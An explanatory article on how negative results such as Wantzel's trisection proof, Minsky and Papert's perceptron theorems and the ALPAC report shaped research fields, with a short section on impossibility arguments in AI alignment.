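# Negative results that redirected research fields, and impossibility arguments in AI alignment

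## What impossibility results claim and how they can be misread

A negative result is a theorem, experiment or expert assessment whose conclusion is that an approach fails or a goal is out of reach. Such results have changed the course of several research fields. Well-known examples are Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 theorems about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and a 1985 theorem about agreement among computers that may crash. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend, also has negative results, and people who work on it disagree about how much those results settle.

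### Four kinds of negative result

An *impossibility theorem* is a proof that nothing in a defined class meets a defined requirement. For example, the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel settled a problem from ancient Greek geometry in 1837 by proving that no construction with ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts.

A *conditional result* holds only if some unproved hypothesis is true. Such results are common in theoretical computer science because it is very hard to prove outright that a problem needs a certain amount of computing time. One example concerns tree edit distance, the least editing needed to turn one labelled tree into another, which biologists use to compare RNA structures. For trees with n vertices, the best general algorithms took time of about n³. Computer scientists had shown that a substantially faster algorithm existed if and only if there was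 also a substantially faster way to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. They conjectured that there was not, so tree edit distance seemed stuck too. Then Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the conjecture with an algorithm, originally found by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that solves the shortest-routes problem in time n^2.9995. The saving is tiny (under one per cent at a million points, going by the exponents alone), but the hypothesis had ruled out any saving of that form. The proved link between the two problems still holds, and it now yields a faster algorithm for tree edit distance. The same paper refuted a related hypothesis about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Eight months earlier, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026), including Vassilevska Williams, had still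 described that hypothesis as central to the field in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

A *failed experiment* is weaker evidence, since it covers only what somebody tried. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had earlier tried something similar, without success, using the algebraic identities behind a famous matrix multiplication method. An identity of Arnold Schönhage's had the properties they needed, so the earlier failure was due to the identities they had first used.

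An *expert assessment* is a judgement by people who know the field. The Académie des Sciences in Paris made such an assessment in 1775, when it decided to stop reviewing proposed solutions to three ancient problems: trisecting the angle, doubling the cube and squaring the circle. Lützen (2011), in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*, traces the conviction behind that decision to Pappus, who around the year 340 declared the first two impossible with ruler and compass and made fun of a colleague for trying. Pappus gave no proof and apparently saw no need for one. Wantzel proved those two impossible in 1837, and Ferdinand Lindemann settled the circle in 1882. The academicians were right, but in 1775 they had little evidence beyond a long record of failed attempts.

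### The parts of an impossibility theorem

The *class* covered by Wantzel's theorem consists of finite sequences of steps. Each step draws a straight line through two existing points or a circle with a known centre and radius, and the points where lines and circles cross can be used in later steps. The *requirement* is to construct exactly one third of a given angle.

The proof turns geometry into algebra. Lines and circles have equations of degree one and two, so each new point comes from solving a quadratic at worst. Wantzel showed that any length reached in this way is a root of an irreducible polynomial (one that does not factor into simpler polynomials with rational coefficients) whose degree is a power of two: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Now try to trisect 60°. The identity cos θ = 4cos³(θ/3) − 3cos(θ/3), together with cos 60° = 1/2, gives for x = cos 20° the equation

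$$8x^3 - 6x - 1 = 0.$$

The only rational numbers that could solve the cubic equation for cos 20°, 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, are ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and ±1/8, and none of them does. A cubic with rational coefficients and no rational root does not factor over the rationals, so cos 20° has degree three. Three is not a power of two, so a 20° angle cannot be constructed with straightedge and compass.

People retelling Wantzel's theorem can easily drop its quantifiers, "every" and "any". Wantzel proved that no single ruler-and-compass method trisects every angle. Some angles can still be trisected, including a right angle, because a 30° angle is easy to construct. If W(m, x) means that method m works on case x, then "no method works on every case" is ¬∃m ∀x W(m, x). "No method works on any case" is ¬∃m ∃x W(m, x), a far stronger claim that is false for angles.

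Every method can fail on some case even when no single case is impossible for all methods. In geometry there is such an impossible case, since no ruler-and-compass method can trisect a 60° angle. Alan Turing proved that no procedure decides, for every computer program, whether the program eventually stops. But if one procedure always answers "stops" and another always answers "runs forever", one of them is right about any given program. The blog post *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009) adds that most programs people actually write are easy to decide. It notes that a program whose only loops have fixed bounds must stop, and that Byron Cook's TERMINATOR project at Microsoft had good success in detecting programs that could hang.

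A *worst-case claim* is that a method fails on at least one case, so it leaves open how the method does on the rest. *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, applies this point to people who can choose their cases. A designer can pick a program that halts, or consider only computations shorter than a quadrillion steps. The page acknowledges that some theorems of this kind still matter in practice. For instance, someone who has to judge whatever program they are given can't choose an easy case, and the problem is worse if an adversary wrote the program.

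The *background assumptions* come last, and people often make them without noticing. Wantzel's proof, for example, assumes a ruler with no marks on it. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989), a survey of limits on what networks of computers can do together, gives a less obvious example. Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist at MIT, had proved with two colleagues that a certain kind of reliable message delivery is impossible over a channel that loses packets, if the packets can carry only a limited stock of labels. The proof assumed a bound on how many packets a message needs in the best case. This assumption looked like a technicality, and they were trying to remove it when other researchers found an algorithm that works without the bound. The algorithm is useless in practice because it slows down with each message, but it showed that the theorem needed the assumption.

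### Overreading, underreading and escape routes

A result's *scope* consists of the class and the requirement. *Overreading* a result means drawing a conclusion wider than its scope, and *underreading* means ignoring or explaining away a result that applies. An *escape route* is an assumption of an impossibility theorem whose removal makes the task, or a useful version of it, possible.

"Trisecting an angle is impossible" overstates the impossibility result, because a compass and a ruler with two marks on it can trisect an angle. Let the angle have its corner at B, with one side along a line that continues past B. Draw a circle around B whose radius equals the distance between the marks, and let A be the point where the other side of the angle meets the circle. Keep the ruler's edge on A and slide it until one mark lies on the circle, at C, and the other lies on the continued line beyond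 B, at D. The lengths DC, CB and BA are now equal. Let b be the angle at D. Triangle BCD has two equal sides, so its angle at B is also b, and angle ACB is 2b. Triangle ABC also has two equal sides, so its angle at A is 2b. The original angle is the exterior angle of triangle ABD at B, so it equals 2b + b, and the angle at D is exactly one third of it.

Trisecting an angle by sliding a marked ruler, a construction that goes back to Archimedes, does not contradict Wantzel's theorem, which covers only an unmarked ruler and compass. Another way around the theorem is to accept an approximate answer. Since 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … adds up to 1/3, repeated halving with ruler and compass can get arbitrarily close to a third of an angle. For a 60° angle, five terms come within a fiftieth of a degree. Both methods should satisfy a carpenter, but neither helps a geometer who wants to know what ruler and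 compass can do.

Amateur trisectors both overread and underread the impossibility theorem. Lützen observes that they take mathematicians to be calling trisection unsolvable by any means, when the theorem concerns only one set of tools. They find this broader claim arrogant. They also suppose that mathematicians infer impossibility from their own failure to solve the problem, and do not realise that there is a proof. In 1778 Condorcet complained that many people gave up useful work for such problems.

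Professionals can also give an impossibility result too little weight. Wantzel published his proof in one of the two leading mathematics journals of the day, but hardly anyone noticed. In *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century*, Lützen (2009) found only one reference to it in the nineteenth-century literature on the classical problems, at the end of a Danish doctoral thesis of 1871. As late as 1940, one historian credited Lindemann with proving all three classical problems impossible. Lützen thinks the proof was neglected mainly because mathematicians of the time saw their job as solving problems and considered it minor to prove that a problem had no solution. The neglect did them little harm, since nearly all of them already believed the conclusion.

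### What such results are good for

Lynch counted over a hundred impossibility proofs in her field and then asked what good they were, since they do not let computers do anything new. Her most obvious answer is that people learn from them when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm. But she thinks most system builders will keep trying after seeing the proof, because their goals are flexible rather than because they are obstinate. A builder who cannot have certainty may settle for a system that works with "sufficiently high probability". The proof then makes the builder state more exactly what the system achieves.

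Lynch's other answers concern the researchers themselves. Nobody can "fake an impossibility proof", because it requires a precise definition of the problem, whereas a loose idea can be enough to design an algorithm. Early papers on how processes take turns with a shared resource were hard to compare because each seemed to solve a slightly different problem. Nobody wrote down a formal model until Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard set out to prove a modest impossibility result. Impossibility proofs also prompt researchers to look for ways around them, and Lynch credits the proofs with many algorithms that use random choices to overcome limits on algorithms that make none.

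She admits that her intuition about whether a task was possible had been wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues therefore alternated between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it. Once they were trying to prove that n processes need about n values of shared memory to take turns fairly. Every plausible proof failed, but the reasons for the failures suggested how an algorithm could work, and the one they then built needed only about n/2 values.

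Physicists call their impossibility theorems no-go theorems. According to *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010), they both love and hate these theorems because they reduce the number of theories worth considering. The philosopher Radin Dardashti thinks physicists have often used them to rule out too much. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) divides such a theorem into a goal G, physical assumptions P, the mathematical structure M that represents them, a framework F (a particular theory, say) in which the derivation takes place, and background physics B. The theorem derives a contradiction, in which P, M and F together imply something that conflicts with G, or that permits G only by conflicting with B. One of the five must then be given up, but logic does not determine which. Physicists usually give up G because it is the only one not yet established.

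His main case is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. Physicists had hoped to merge the symmetries of space and time with the "internal" symmetries that relate types of particle to each other, partly to explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass. Coleman and Mandula showed that under five stated conditions the two kinds can only exist together without interacting, and most work on the idea stopped. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups with other aims combined them anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. Their first papers did not mention the theorem. The theorem did not rule out their work because, beyond the five conditions, Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that a structure called a Lie algebra describes the symmetries. The three groups had used a more general structure, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s.

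Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best read as "go theorems", or lists of places to look, and that they are unreliable grounds for closing a research programme until people have explored the alternatives. If the alternatives also fail, the case for impossibility grows stronger. He also warns that a proof against one goal does not carry over to a weaker goal. For example, Cuffaro (2015) argues in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* that certain theorems that constrain any theory of nature with purely local causes do not bear on whether engineers can build a classical device that reproduces quantum statistics.

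Dardashti's historical evidence is biased, because his list consists largely of theorems that somebody found a way around, so it doesn't show how often that happens. His argument also fits physics better than geometry, as he partly acknowledges. Nobody can get around Wantzel's theorem by changing the mathematical framework, because the question was what ruler and compass can construct. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, build on his account and are more selective. They compare a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock, where the proof shows only that one setting fails to open it, but they accept that some theorems have assumptions that can barely be changed. They add that the goal in a theorem is often a simplified stand-in for what people need. For example, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings into a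 group ranking meets a short list of fairness conditions. But when the US Forest Service planned land use with oil companies and local industries in the 1990s, it needed a plan that those involved would accept as fair, which did not require a rule that met Arrow's conditions.

### Why people look for impossibility results about alignment

*Alignment* means making AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend. Writers differ over whose intentions count, and some define the word differently. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines it as a property of a group of systems in which each gains at least as much from working together as it would if some acted selfishly.

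Some AI safety researchers look for impossibility theorems partly for Lynch's reasons, as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" to researchers and policymakers. They also want safety research to start from the limits of any possible AI and work inwards, so that it does not always lag behind the latest system. Another reason, specific to safety, is that people who study it often want worst-case guarantees, because they assume an ideal adversary will find any case that goes wrong. For them, a proof that no method works on every case is bad news even if the failures are rare.

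The results that Brcic and Yampolskiy survey vary widely in strength. They mark some as proved and others as unproved, and list one theorem on the uncontrollability of AI as proved only under degenerate conditions. They found that some theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. Their firmest conclusion is that Turing's result and others in its family rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. Even a system that fails once in a billion years does not meet that requirement.

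Much of the case against alignment consists of *pessimistic arguments*, which are informal arguments that an effort will probably fail, without a proof that it must. The scope of such an argument is harder to determine than that of Wantzel's theorem, because its author has usually not specified the class of systems it covers or the requirement they would have to meet. A reader looking for a way around it has to reconstruct both.

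## Perceptrons (1969) and the decline of neural network research

A perceptron is a machine that sorts pictures into two classes by adding up weighted evidence. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in 1958 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. It soon became the best-known *neural network*, a system of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that is trained on examples rather than programmed. In 1969 Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons*, proved theorems about what such machines can and cannot do. They also gave a short, informal judgement about larger networks, without proof. Research on neural networks had shrunk by then and stayed small until the 1980s, and many short histories give the book as the reason.

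### The machine and its order

Rosenblatt's Mark 1 perceptron had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 association units and 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 sensors. Those connections were fixed, and training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs.

Minsky and Papert worked with an abstract version. Let R be the set of points on the retina and X the set of active points, which make up the picture. A *predicate* is a statement about X that is either true (1) or false (0), such as "X is a circle". The machine has a fixed stock of *partial predicates* φ₁, φ₂, …, φₘ, which play the part of the association units. Each has a weight α, and there is a threshold θ. The output is 1 exactly when

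$$\alpha_1\varphi_1(X) + \alpha_2\varphi_2(X) + \dots + \alpha_m\varphi_m(X) > \theta.$$

Their simplest example is a seesaw with seven equally spaced places for pebbles. The input φᵢ is 1 if there is a pebble at place i, the weight of φᵢ is i − 4, and the threshold θ is 0. The output is 1 exactly when the seesaw tips to the right.

Training a perceptron means showing it examples and, when it gets one wrong, raising or lowering the weights of the partial predicates that were true for that example. Rosenblatt's group proved that if some setting of the weights classifies all the examples correctly, this procedure finds such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe the result at first, but it was correct. He and Papert objected that this guarantee was weak, since a machine that tried every combination of weights in turn would also eventually find a correct setting.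 They also asked for which predicates a correct setting exists.

That question is trivial unless the partial predicates are limited, because one of them could compute the answer by itself. The main limit is *order*. A perceptron has order k or less if none of its partial predicates depends on more than k points. The order of a predicate is the smallest k for which some perceptron of order k computes it, with any number of partial predicates and any weights. Some interesting predicates, such as convexity, have a low order. A figure fails to be convex exactly when it contains two points p and r but lacks some point q on the line segment between them. Partial predicates that each check one such triplet are enough to detect convexity, so its order is at most 3, however large the retina is.

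### Parity

The parity predicate is true when the number of active points is odd. Its order is |R|, the number of points on the retina, so at least one partial predicate must depend on every point. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) gives the proof in modern notation. The proof assumes that a perceptron of order k computes parity over n points and shows that k must equal n.

The variable xᵢ is 1 if point i is active and 0 otherwise. Any partial predicate that depends on k points equals a weighted sum of products of these variables, with at most k variables in each product. For example, "exactly one of points 1 and 2 is active" equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The machine's weighted sum of partial predicates, S(X), therefore has the same form.

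Shuffling the points of the retina does not change how many of them are active. So if S(X) is above θ for every odd figure and at or below θ for every even one, the same is true after any shuffle. Now average S over all n! shuffles. An average of numbers above θ is above θ, and an average of numbers at or below θ stays at or below it, so the averaged sum still computes parity. (The step works only for the sum as a whole. Liu's text averages each product separately, and a single product does not equal its average.)

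In the averaged sum, all products of j variables have the same coefficient, bⱼ. When t points are active, the number of those products equal to 1 is the number of ways to choose j points out of t. The averaged sum therefore depends only on t:

$$f(t) = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2\binom{t}{2} + \dots + b_k\binom{t}{k}.$$

This is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. Parity requires f(0) ≤ θ, f(1) > θ, f(2) ≤ θ and so on up to f(n). We can raise θ slightly so that none of these values equals it. The curve then crosses the threshold between each whole number and the next, n times in all. A polynomial of degree k can cross a horizontal line at most k times, so k is at least n, and it cannot be more than n because there are only n points.

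With two points, parity is *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. If each partial predicate depends on a single point, f is a straight line and f(1) lies halfway between f(0) and f(2). Neither f(0) nor f(2) is above θ, so f(1) cannot be either, and the machine fails. If the machine can also use the product x₁x₂, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ with a threshold of ½ gives the right answer in all four cases.

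With three points, a machine of order two would make f a quadratic, and every quadratic satisfies f(3) + 3f(1) = 3f(2) + f(0). Parity needs the left side to be more than 4θ and the right side to be at most 4θ. Allowing the product of all three variables removes the contradiction:

$$x_1+x_2+x_3-2(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)+4x_1x_2x_3.$$

This sum equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 when zero, one, two and three points are active.

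Another difficulty is that the coefficients, which begin 1, −2 and 4, keep growing. If the sum has to be at least 1 for odd figures and at most 0 for even ones, the coefficient for a product of j variables must be at least 2^(j−1) in size, as Liu shows from a later chapter of the book. On the Mark 1's retina, the product of all 400 variables would need a weight at least 2³⁹⁹ in size, a number with 121 digits. This bound assumes that the partial predicates are plain products. A partial predicate that was itself parity could have a weight of 1, but it would then compute the whole answer by itself.

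### Connectedness

A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons of any fixed order, meaning a fixed limit on how many points each partial predicate can depend on, cannot test for connectedness once the retina is large enough. On a 100 × 100 retina whose opposite edges are joined, a perceptron would need partial predicates that each depend on many hundreds of points.

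Minsky and Papert gave a short proof for a related class, *diameter-limited* perceptrons, in which each partial predicate depends only on points within some small distance of each other. The proof uses four figures, which can be drawn as three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short vertical link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is connected.

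If the bars are long enough, no partial predicate depends on both ends of the figure. With both links up, the figure is in two pieces, so the weighted sum must not exceed the threshold. Turning the left link down changes the sum by some amount a, and turning the right link down changes it by some amount b, regardless of the other link's position. Either change alone connects the figure and must raise the sum above the threshold, so a and b are both positive. Making both changes therefore raises the sum further, and the machine accepts a figure that is in two pieces. The problem is again exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure as inputs.

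Counting crossings also works for perceptrons of limited order. In Liu's version, the grid has 2m + 1 rows of 4m² points each, and every odd-numbered row is full. The figure is connected exactly when each of the m even-numbered rows has at least one active point, which joins the full rows on either side. For a whole number t from 0 to 2m, put (t − 1)² active points in the first even-numbered row, (t − 3)² in the next, and so on up to (t − 2m + 1)² in the last. One of these rows is empty when t is odd and none is when t is even, so the figure alternates between connected and disconnected as t increases. Averaging within the rows turns a perceptron of order k into a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k. This polynomial must cross the perceptron's threshold 2m times, so its degree is at least 2m and k is at least m, which is about half the cube root of the number of points on the grid.

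An ordinary computer program can easily test whether a figure is connected. It starts at one active point, marks the active points next to it, then marks their active neighbours, and continues until it finds no more. If an unmarked active point remains, the figure is in more than one piece. The book also describes a small serial machine that tests connectedness while storing only two positions on the grid. The impossibility result therefore applies only to a class of machines, just as Wantzel's theorem applies only to ruler-and-compass constructions.

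Adding layers also gets around these limits. A network can compute exclusive-or with only one *hidden unit* between the inputs and the output. This unit switches on when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. To compute parity over any number of points, a network can chain such circuits, combining the first two points, then that result with the third point, and so on. No unit in the chain has more than three inputs.

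### The judgement about several layers

Neural network researchers knew the limits of a single layer before *Perceptrons* came out. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the main history of the episode, cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to illustrate them. Hawkins noted that several layers could compute any logical function, but nobody had a general way to train the intermediate ones. When a layered network gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the output weights or in any of the hidden units, and Rosenblatt's correction rule gives no way to tell which.

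Rosenblatt had been open about most of this. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration behind that report, a simulated perceptron distinguished squares on the left from squares on the right in 97 of 100 trials. It could not have distinguished squares from triangles if both had been placed at random, because it compared pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina. Rosenblatt explained this in his papers, and his 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics* ended with fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a larger machine. The two he called most baffling were separating a figure from its background, which is closely tied to connectedness, and recognising abstract relations.

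Minsky and Papert's main contributions on connectedness were therefore a proof and a measure of how fast the difficulty grows. Papert later said that they sometimes took years to prove an intuition or find that it was wrong.

Minsky and Papert did far less work on machines with several learned layers than on machines with one. In section 13.2 of *Perceptrons*, in a passage that Olazaran quotes, they list the perceptron's attractions, including its learning theorem, and see no reason to suppose that these carry over to a machine with many layers. They call it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They add that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why no interesting learning theorem exists for such a machine.

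This is a brief, pessimistic argument. Olazaran treats the wording as clever rhetoric, meant to protect against later discoveries. It can also be taken at face value, since Minsky and Papert label the judgement as intuition and invite people to overturn it. Either way, the theorems lend the judgement little support. The book itself defines a two-layer machine, the Gamba perceptron, whose partial predicates may depend on the whole retina as long as each only tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. The limits on order do not restrict this machine. It can compute parity over n points with n partial predicates, "at least 1 point is active", "at least 2 points are active" and so on, weighted alternately +1 and −1.

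David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected to the book's scope in a 1970 review. He wrote that nobody who worked on perceptrons regarded the one-layer machine as typical, and that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary handhold" as the finished structure. He also argued that a model of human perception need not detect parity or connectedness, because people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or which of the two mazes on the book's cover is connected. This is a fair defense of a brain model, but a weaker one for the groups that wanted useful machines. Block had no method for training several layers and could say only that the larger machines were mostly unexplored.

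Olazaran concludes that nothing in the book's case against neural networks was intrinsically compelling. He is a sociologist who holds that a scientific dispute ends when one side gathers more allies, and that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of winning and cannot be its cause. His evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Block and Bernard Widrow, a Stanford engineer who led another neural network group, disputed the book's relevance to the machines they cared about, but not its theorems. Widrow called the book good mathematics.

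### Whether the book ended the field

In a 1981 profile, Minsky took credit for stopping research on perceptrons. He said that people had published several thousand papers on them before *Perceptrons* "put a stop to those", and that ten years had passed without another significant one. Neural networks were back in fashion by the time Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, told the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. Papert admitted to "some hostility" and said that part of their drive came from seeing money and effort wasted on misleading practical applications, but he denied that they had set out to close the subject. By his count, more than half of the book consists of favourable findings about perceptrons. He thought researchers misread it because they were looking for one universal mechanism of intelligence and wanted a verdict for or against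 each candidate.

The dates count against Minsky's version. Olazaran interviewed members of the main American groups in 1989 and found that two of the three had left the field by about 1965 or 1966. Widrow's group had a rule for training the first layer of a two-layer network if they fixed the second layer in advance, but never found one for when both were free to change. "We tried, and tried, and tried," he recalled, and he put his departure down mainly to that failure. His one-layer training method meanwhile worked very well in antennas, and engineers later used it in modems and telephone echo cancellers. (He also told Olazaran that the book's theorems were irrelevant because his own networks were much more sophisticated, which they were, though he could not train them.)

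Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute ran into the same obstacle with a machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in 1965 that there were no efficient rules for training all the layers together. The group was also running out of money. It hired a former student of Minsky's to teach its members LISP, the programming language of *symbolic AI*, an approach that represents knowledge as symbols and rules. The group went on to build a mobile robot named Shakey.

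Rosenblatt was still working on Tobermory, a large perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, when he died in a boating accident in 1971. He had lost most of his funding by then, though the surviving figures are rough. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that the office had funds of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never obtained ARPA money on that scale, and Denicoff was certain that he had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared. Richard O'Brien, a Cornell colleague, said at a memorial that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year from several agencies. O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which required research funded by the 1970 Pentagon budget to have direct military relevance.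 The amounts in the two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither man gave the book as the cause.

The publication date is not a clean test, however, because Minsky's arguments circulated long before 1969. He had debated Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. In a widely read 1961 paper, he wrote that perceptrons with random connections could probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts. He and Papert began their joint study in about 1963, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that its main points had had an effect by the mid-1960s. Minsky had also consulted for Rosen's group. "I know he knocked the hell out of our perceptron business," Rosen said. When the group asked ARPA to fund the robot, Rosen found the project hard to sell because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew his team's background.

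Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote in 1989 of the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's opposition and political hostility. He was describing the years after the first groups had left, when the book could have discouraged newcomers. All these recollections date from after the field had revived, when its veterans had old grievances. What Minsky said in 1981 and Papert in 1988 may be biased too, since Minsky had reason to exaggerate his victory and Papert had reason to play it down.

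On this evidence, the lack of a training method, not the book, was the main cause of the mid-1960s collapse. Rapid progress in symbolic AI and digital computers also drew researchers away. The book, which Olazaran calls the "last push", helped establish the belief that neural networks could not work, when the halt might otherwise have been temporary. The theorems could not justify that belief, since they did not cover the larger networks. By 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, could cite the absence of any specific competing hypothesis as evidence for their own.

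The decline was also less complete than Minsky suggested. Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen, Kunihiko Fukushima, Christoph von der Malsburg and others kept studying neural networks through the 1970s, though most of their work was closer to brain science and psychology than to AI. In Britain, the Lighthill report of 1973 gave such work about as much space as it gave symbolic AI.

### Back-propagation and the 1988 edition

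The missing training method needed little more than calculus. The units in Rosenblatt's machines switched abruptly at their thresholds, so a small change in a hidden unit's weights usually left the output unchanged and did not show which direction would reduce the error. *Back-propagation* uses units whose output rises smoothly, so the chain rule can give how a slight change in any weight would affect the error at the output. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Paul Werbos described such a method in his 1974 doctoral thesis but attracted little notice. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

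Back-propagation can settle on poor weights even when good ones exist, so it did not provide the powerful convergence theorem that section 13.2 had mentioned as a possibility. Like the system builders Lynch described, its users gave up a general guarantee of finding good weights and kept the part of the goal they needed.

The early demonstrations were small. In one, a network with a hidden layer took 2,232 training steps to learn exclusive-or, 558 for each of the four possible inputs. Papert asked whether people should be more impressed that the network had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. He wanted a theory of tasks that would explain the number. He also thought the story of powerful new networks was "seriously exaggerated".

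Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with the old text and a new prologue and epilogue. In the epilogue they conjectured that training of this kind would not scale up from small demonstrations to large problems. They had raised a similar worry in 1969 about experiments that ignored what happens when a small model grows to a useful size. The concern was reasonable at the time, since even supporters of the new methods said that they worked well on small tasks and needed to become faster. Computers were also far too slow to test the conjecture properly. Olazaran reports a 1987 estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that simulating the brain in real time would take at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. If prices kept falling at the same rate, that much computing power would cost three million dollars in about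 2015.

The conjecture was wrong. Developers now use back-propagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, including the large language models behind chatbots. Like the "sterile" remark of 1969, the conjecture was an informal forecast about machines that the theorems did not cover. The theorems still hold, and a single layer of weights over local partial predicates cannot compute parity or connectedness.

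In the foreword to a later reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) says that whether the book killed research on perceptrons is "the wrong question." He thinks it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert understood that the researchers of the 1960s and 1980s had missed, and he suspects that recent work on deep networks lacks it too. One candidate is the argument in the book's introduction that nobody can sensibly judge a scheme of parallel computation without knowing how far the problems it is meant to solve break down into local parts. Success at scale does not supply that knowledge, because a network may learn a task without anyone being able to explain why that task was easy and another was hard.

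## The ALPAC and Lighthill reports and public funding for AI

Unlike *Perceptrons*, which centred on theorems, two other famous negative results from the early decades of AI were expert assessments that funding bodies requested to help them decide what to fund. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences advised three government agencies on machine translation. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. Many histories credit the two reports with ending research programmes, although neither proved that anything was impossible.

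### The ALPAC report on machine translation

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade. In October they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. Its chairman, John Pierce, was a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. Reassessing the report thirty years later in *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) points out that two other members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

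ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible grounds for public support. Research could be intellectually worthwhile, or it could promise early savings or meet a practical need. The funding agencies' aims had been mostly practical, so the committee asked whether they needed machine translation. It found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that hired freelancers, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less.

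The only large American service that used machine translation was at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, where people corrected the computer's output before anyone else read it. ALPAC compared it with the alternatives:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine translation with human editing | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | not given |
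| Air Force contractors | $33 | usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 50 pages in 15 days |

The prices are not quite comparable. The Air Force counted Russian words and the Joint Publications Research Service counted English ones, and English usually needs more words, so the real gap was somewhat smaller. But the price of machine translation left out overheads and equipment. Most of the delay and over 70 per cent of the cost came from people editing the output and assembling the final document.

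To judge translation quality, the committee relied partly on a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. Readers of physics texts were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower with unedited machine output than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing reduced these losses to 3, 11 and 13 per cent. In the earth sciences, editing hardly improved comprehension, which was 25 per cent lower with raw output and 23 per cent lower with edited output.

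The committee also printed four machine translations of a Russian passage on space biology. One system translated cells of various tissues as "cages of different fabrics". ALPAC remarked that the output of a 1954 public demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM had been easier to read. Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems translated unprepared text. Two of the four were still experimental. The comparison does show that the demonstration was a poor guide to performance on ordinary text, which was part of ALPAC's point.

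Hutchins also found the committee selective in how it presented translators' views on editing machine output. Of 22 translators who tried it, eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six noticed little difference, but the report's main text includes a long quotation from one who disliked it.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but added that nobody could guarantee this. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee that unedited output was useless but that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. He thought a machine would first have to understand what it was translating. The committee agreed that such research was worth pursuing as science.

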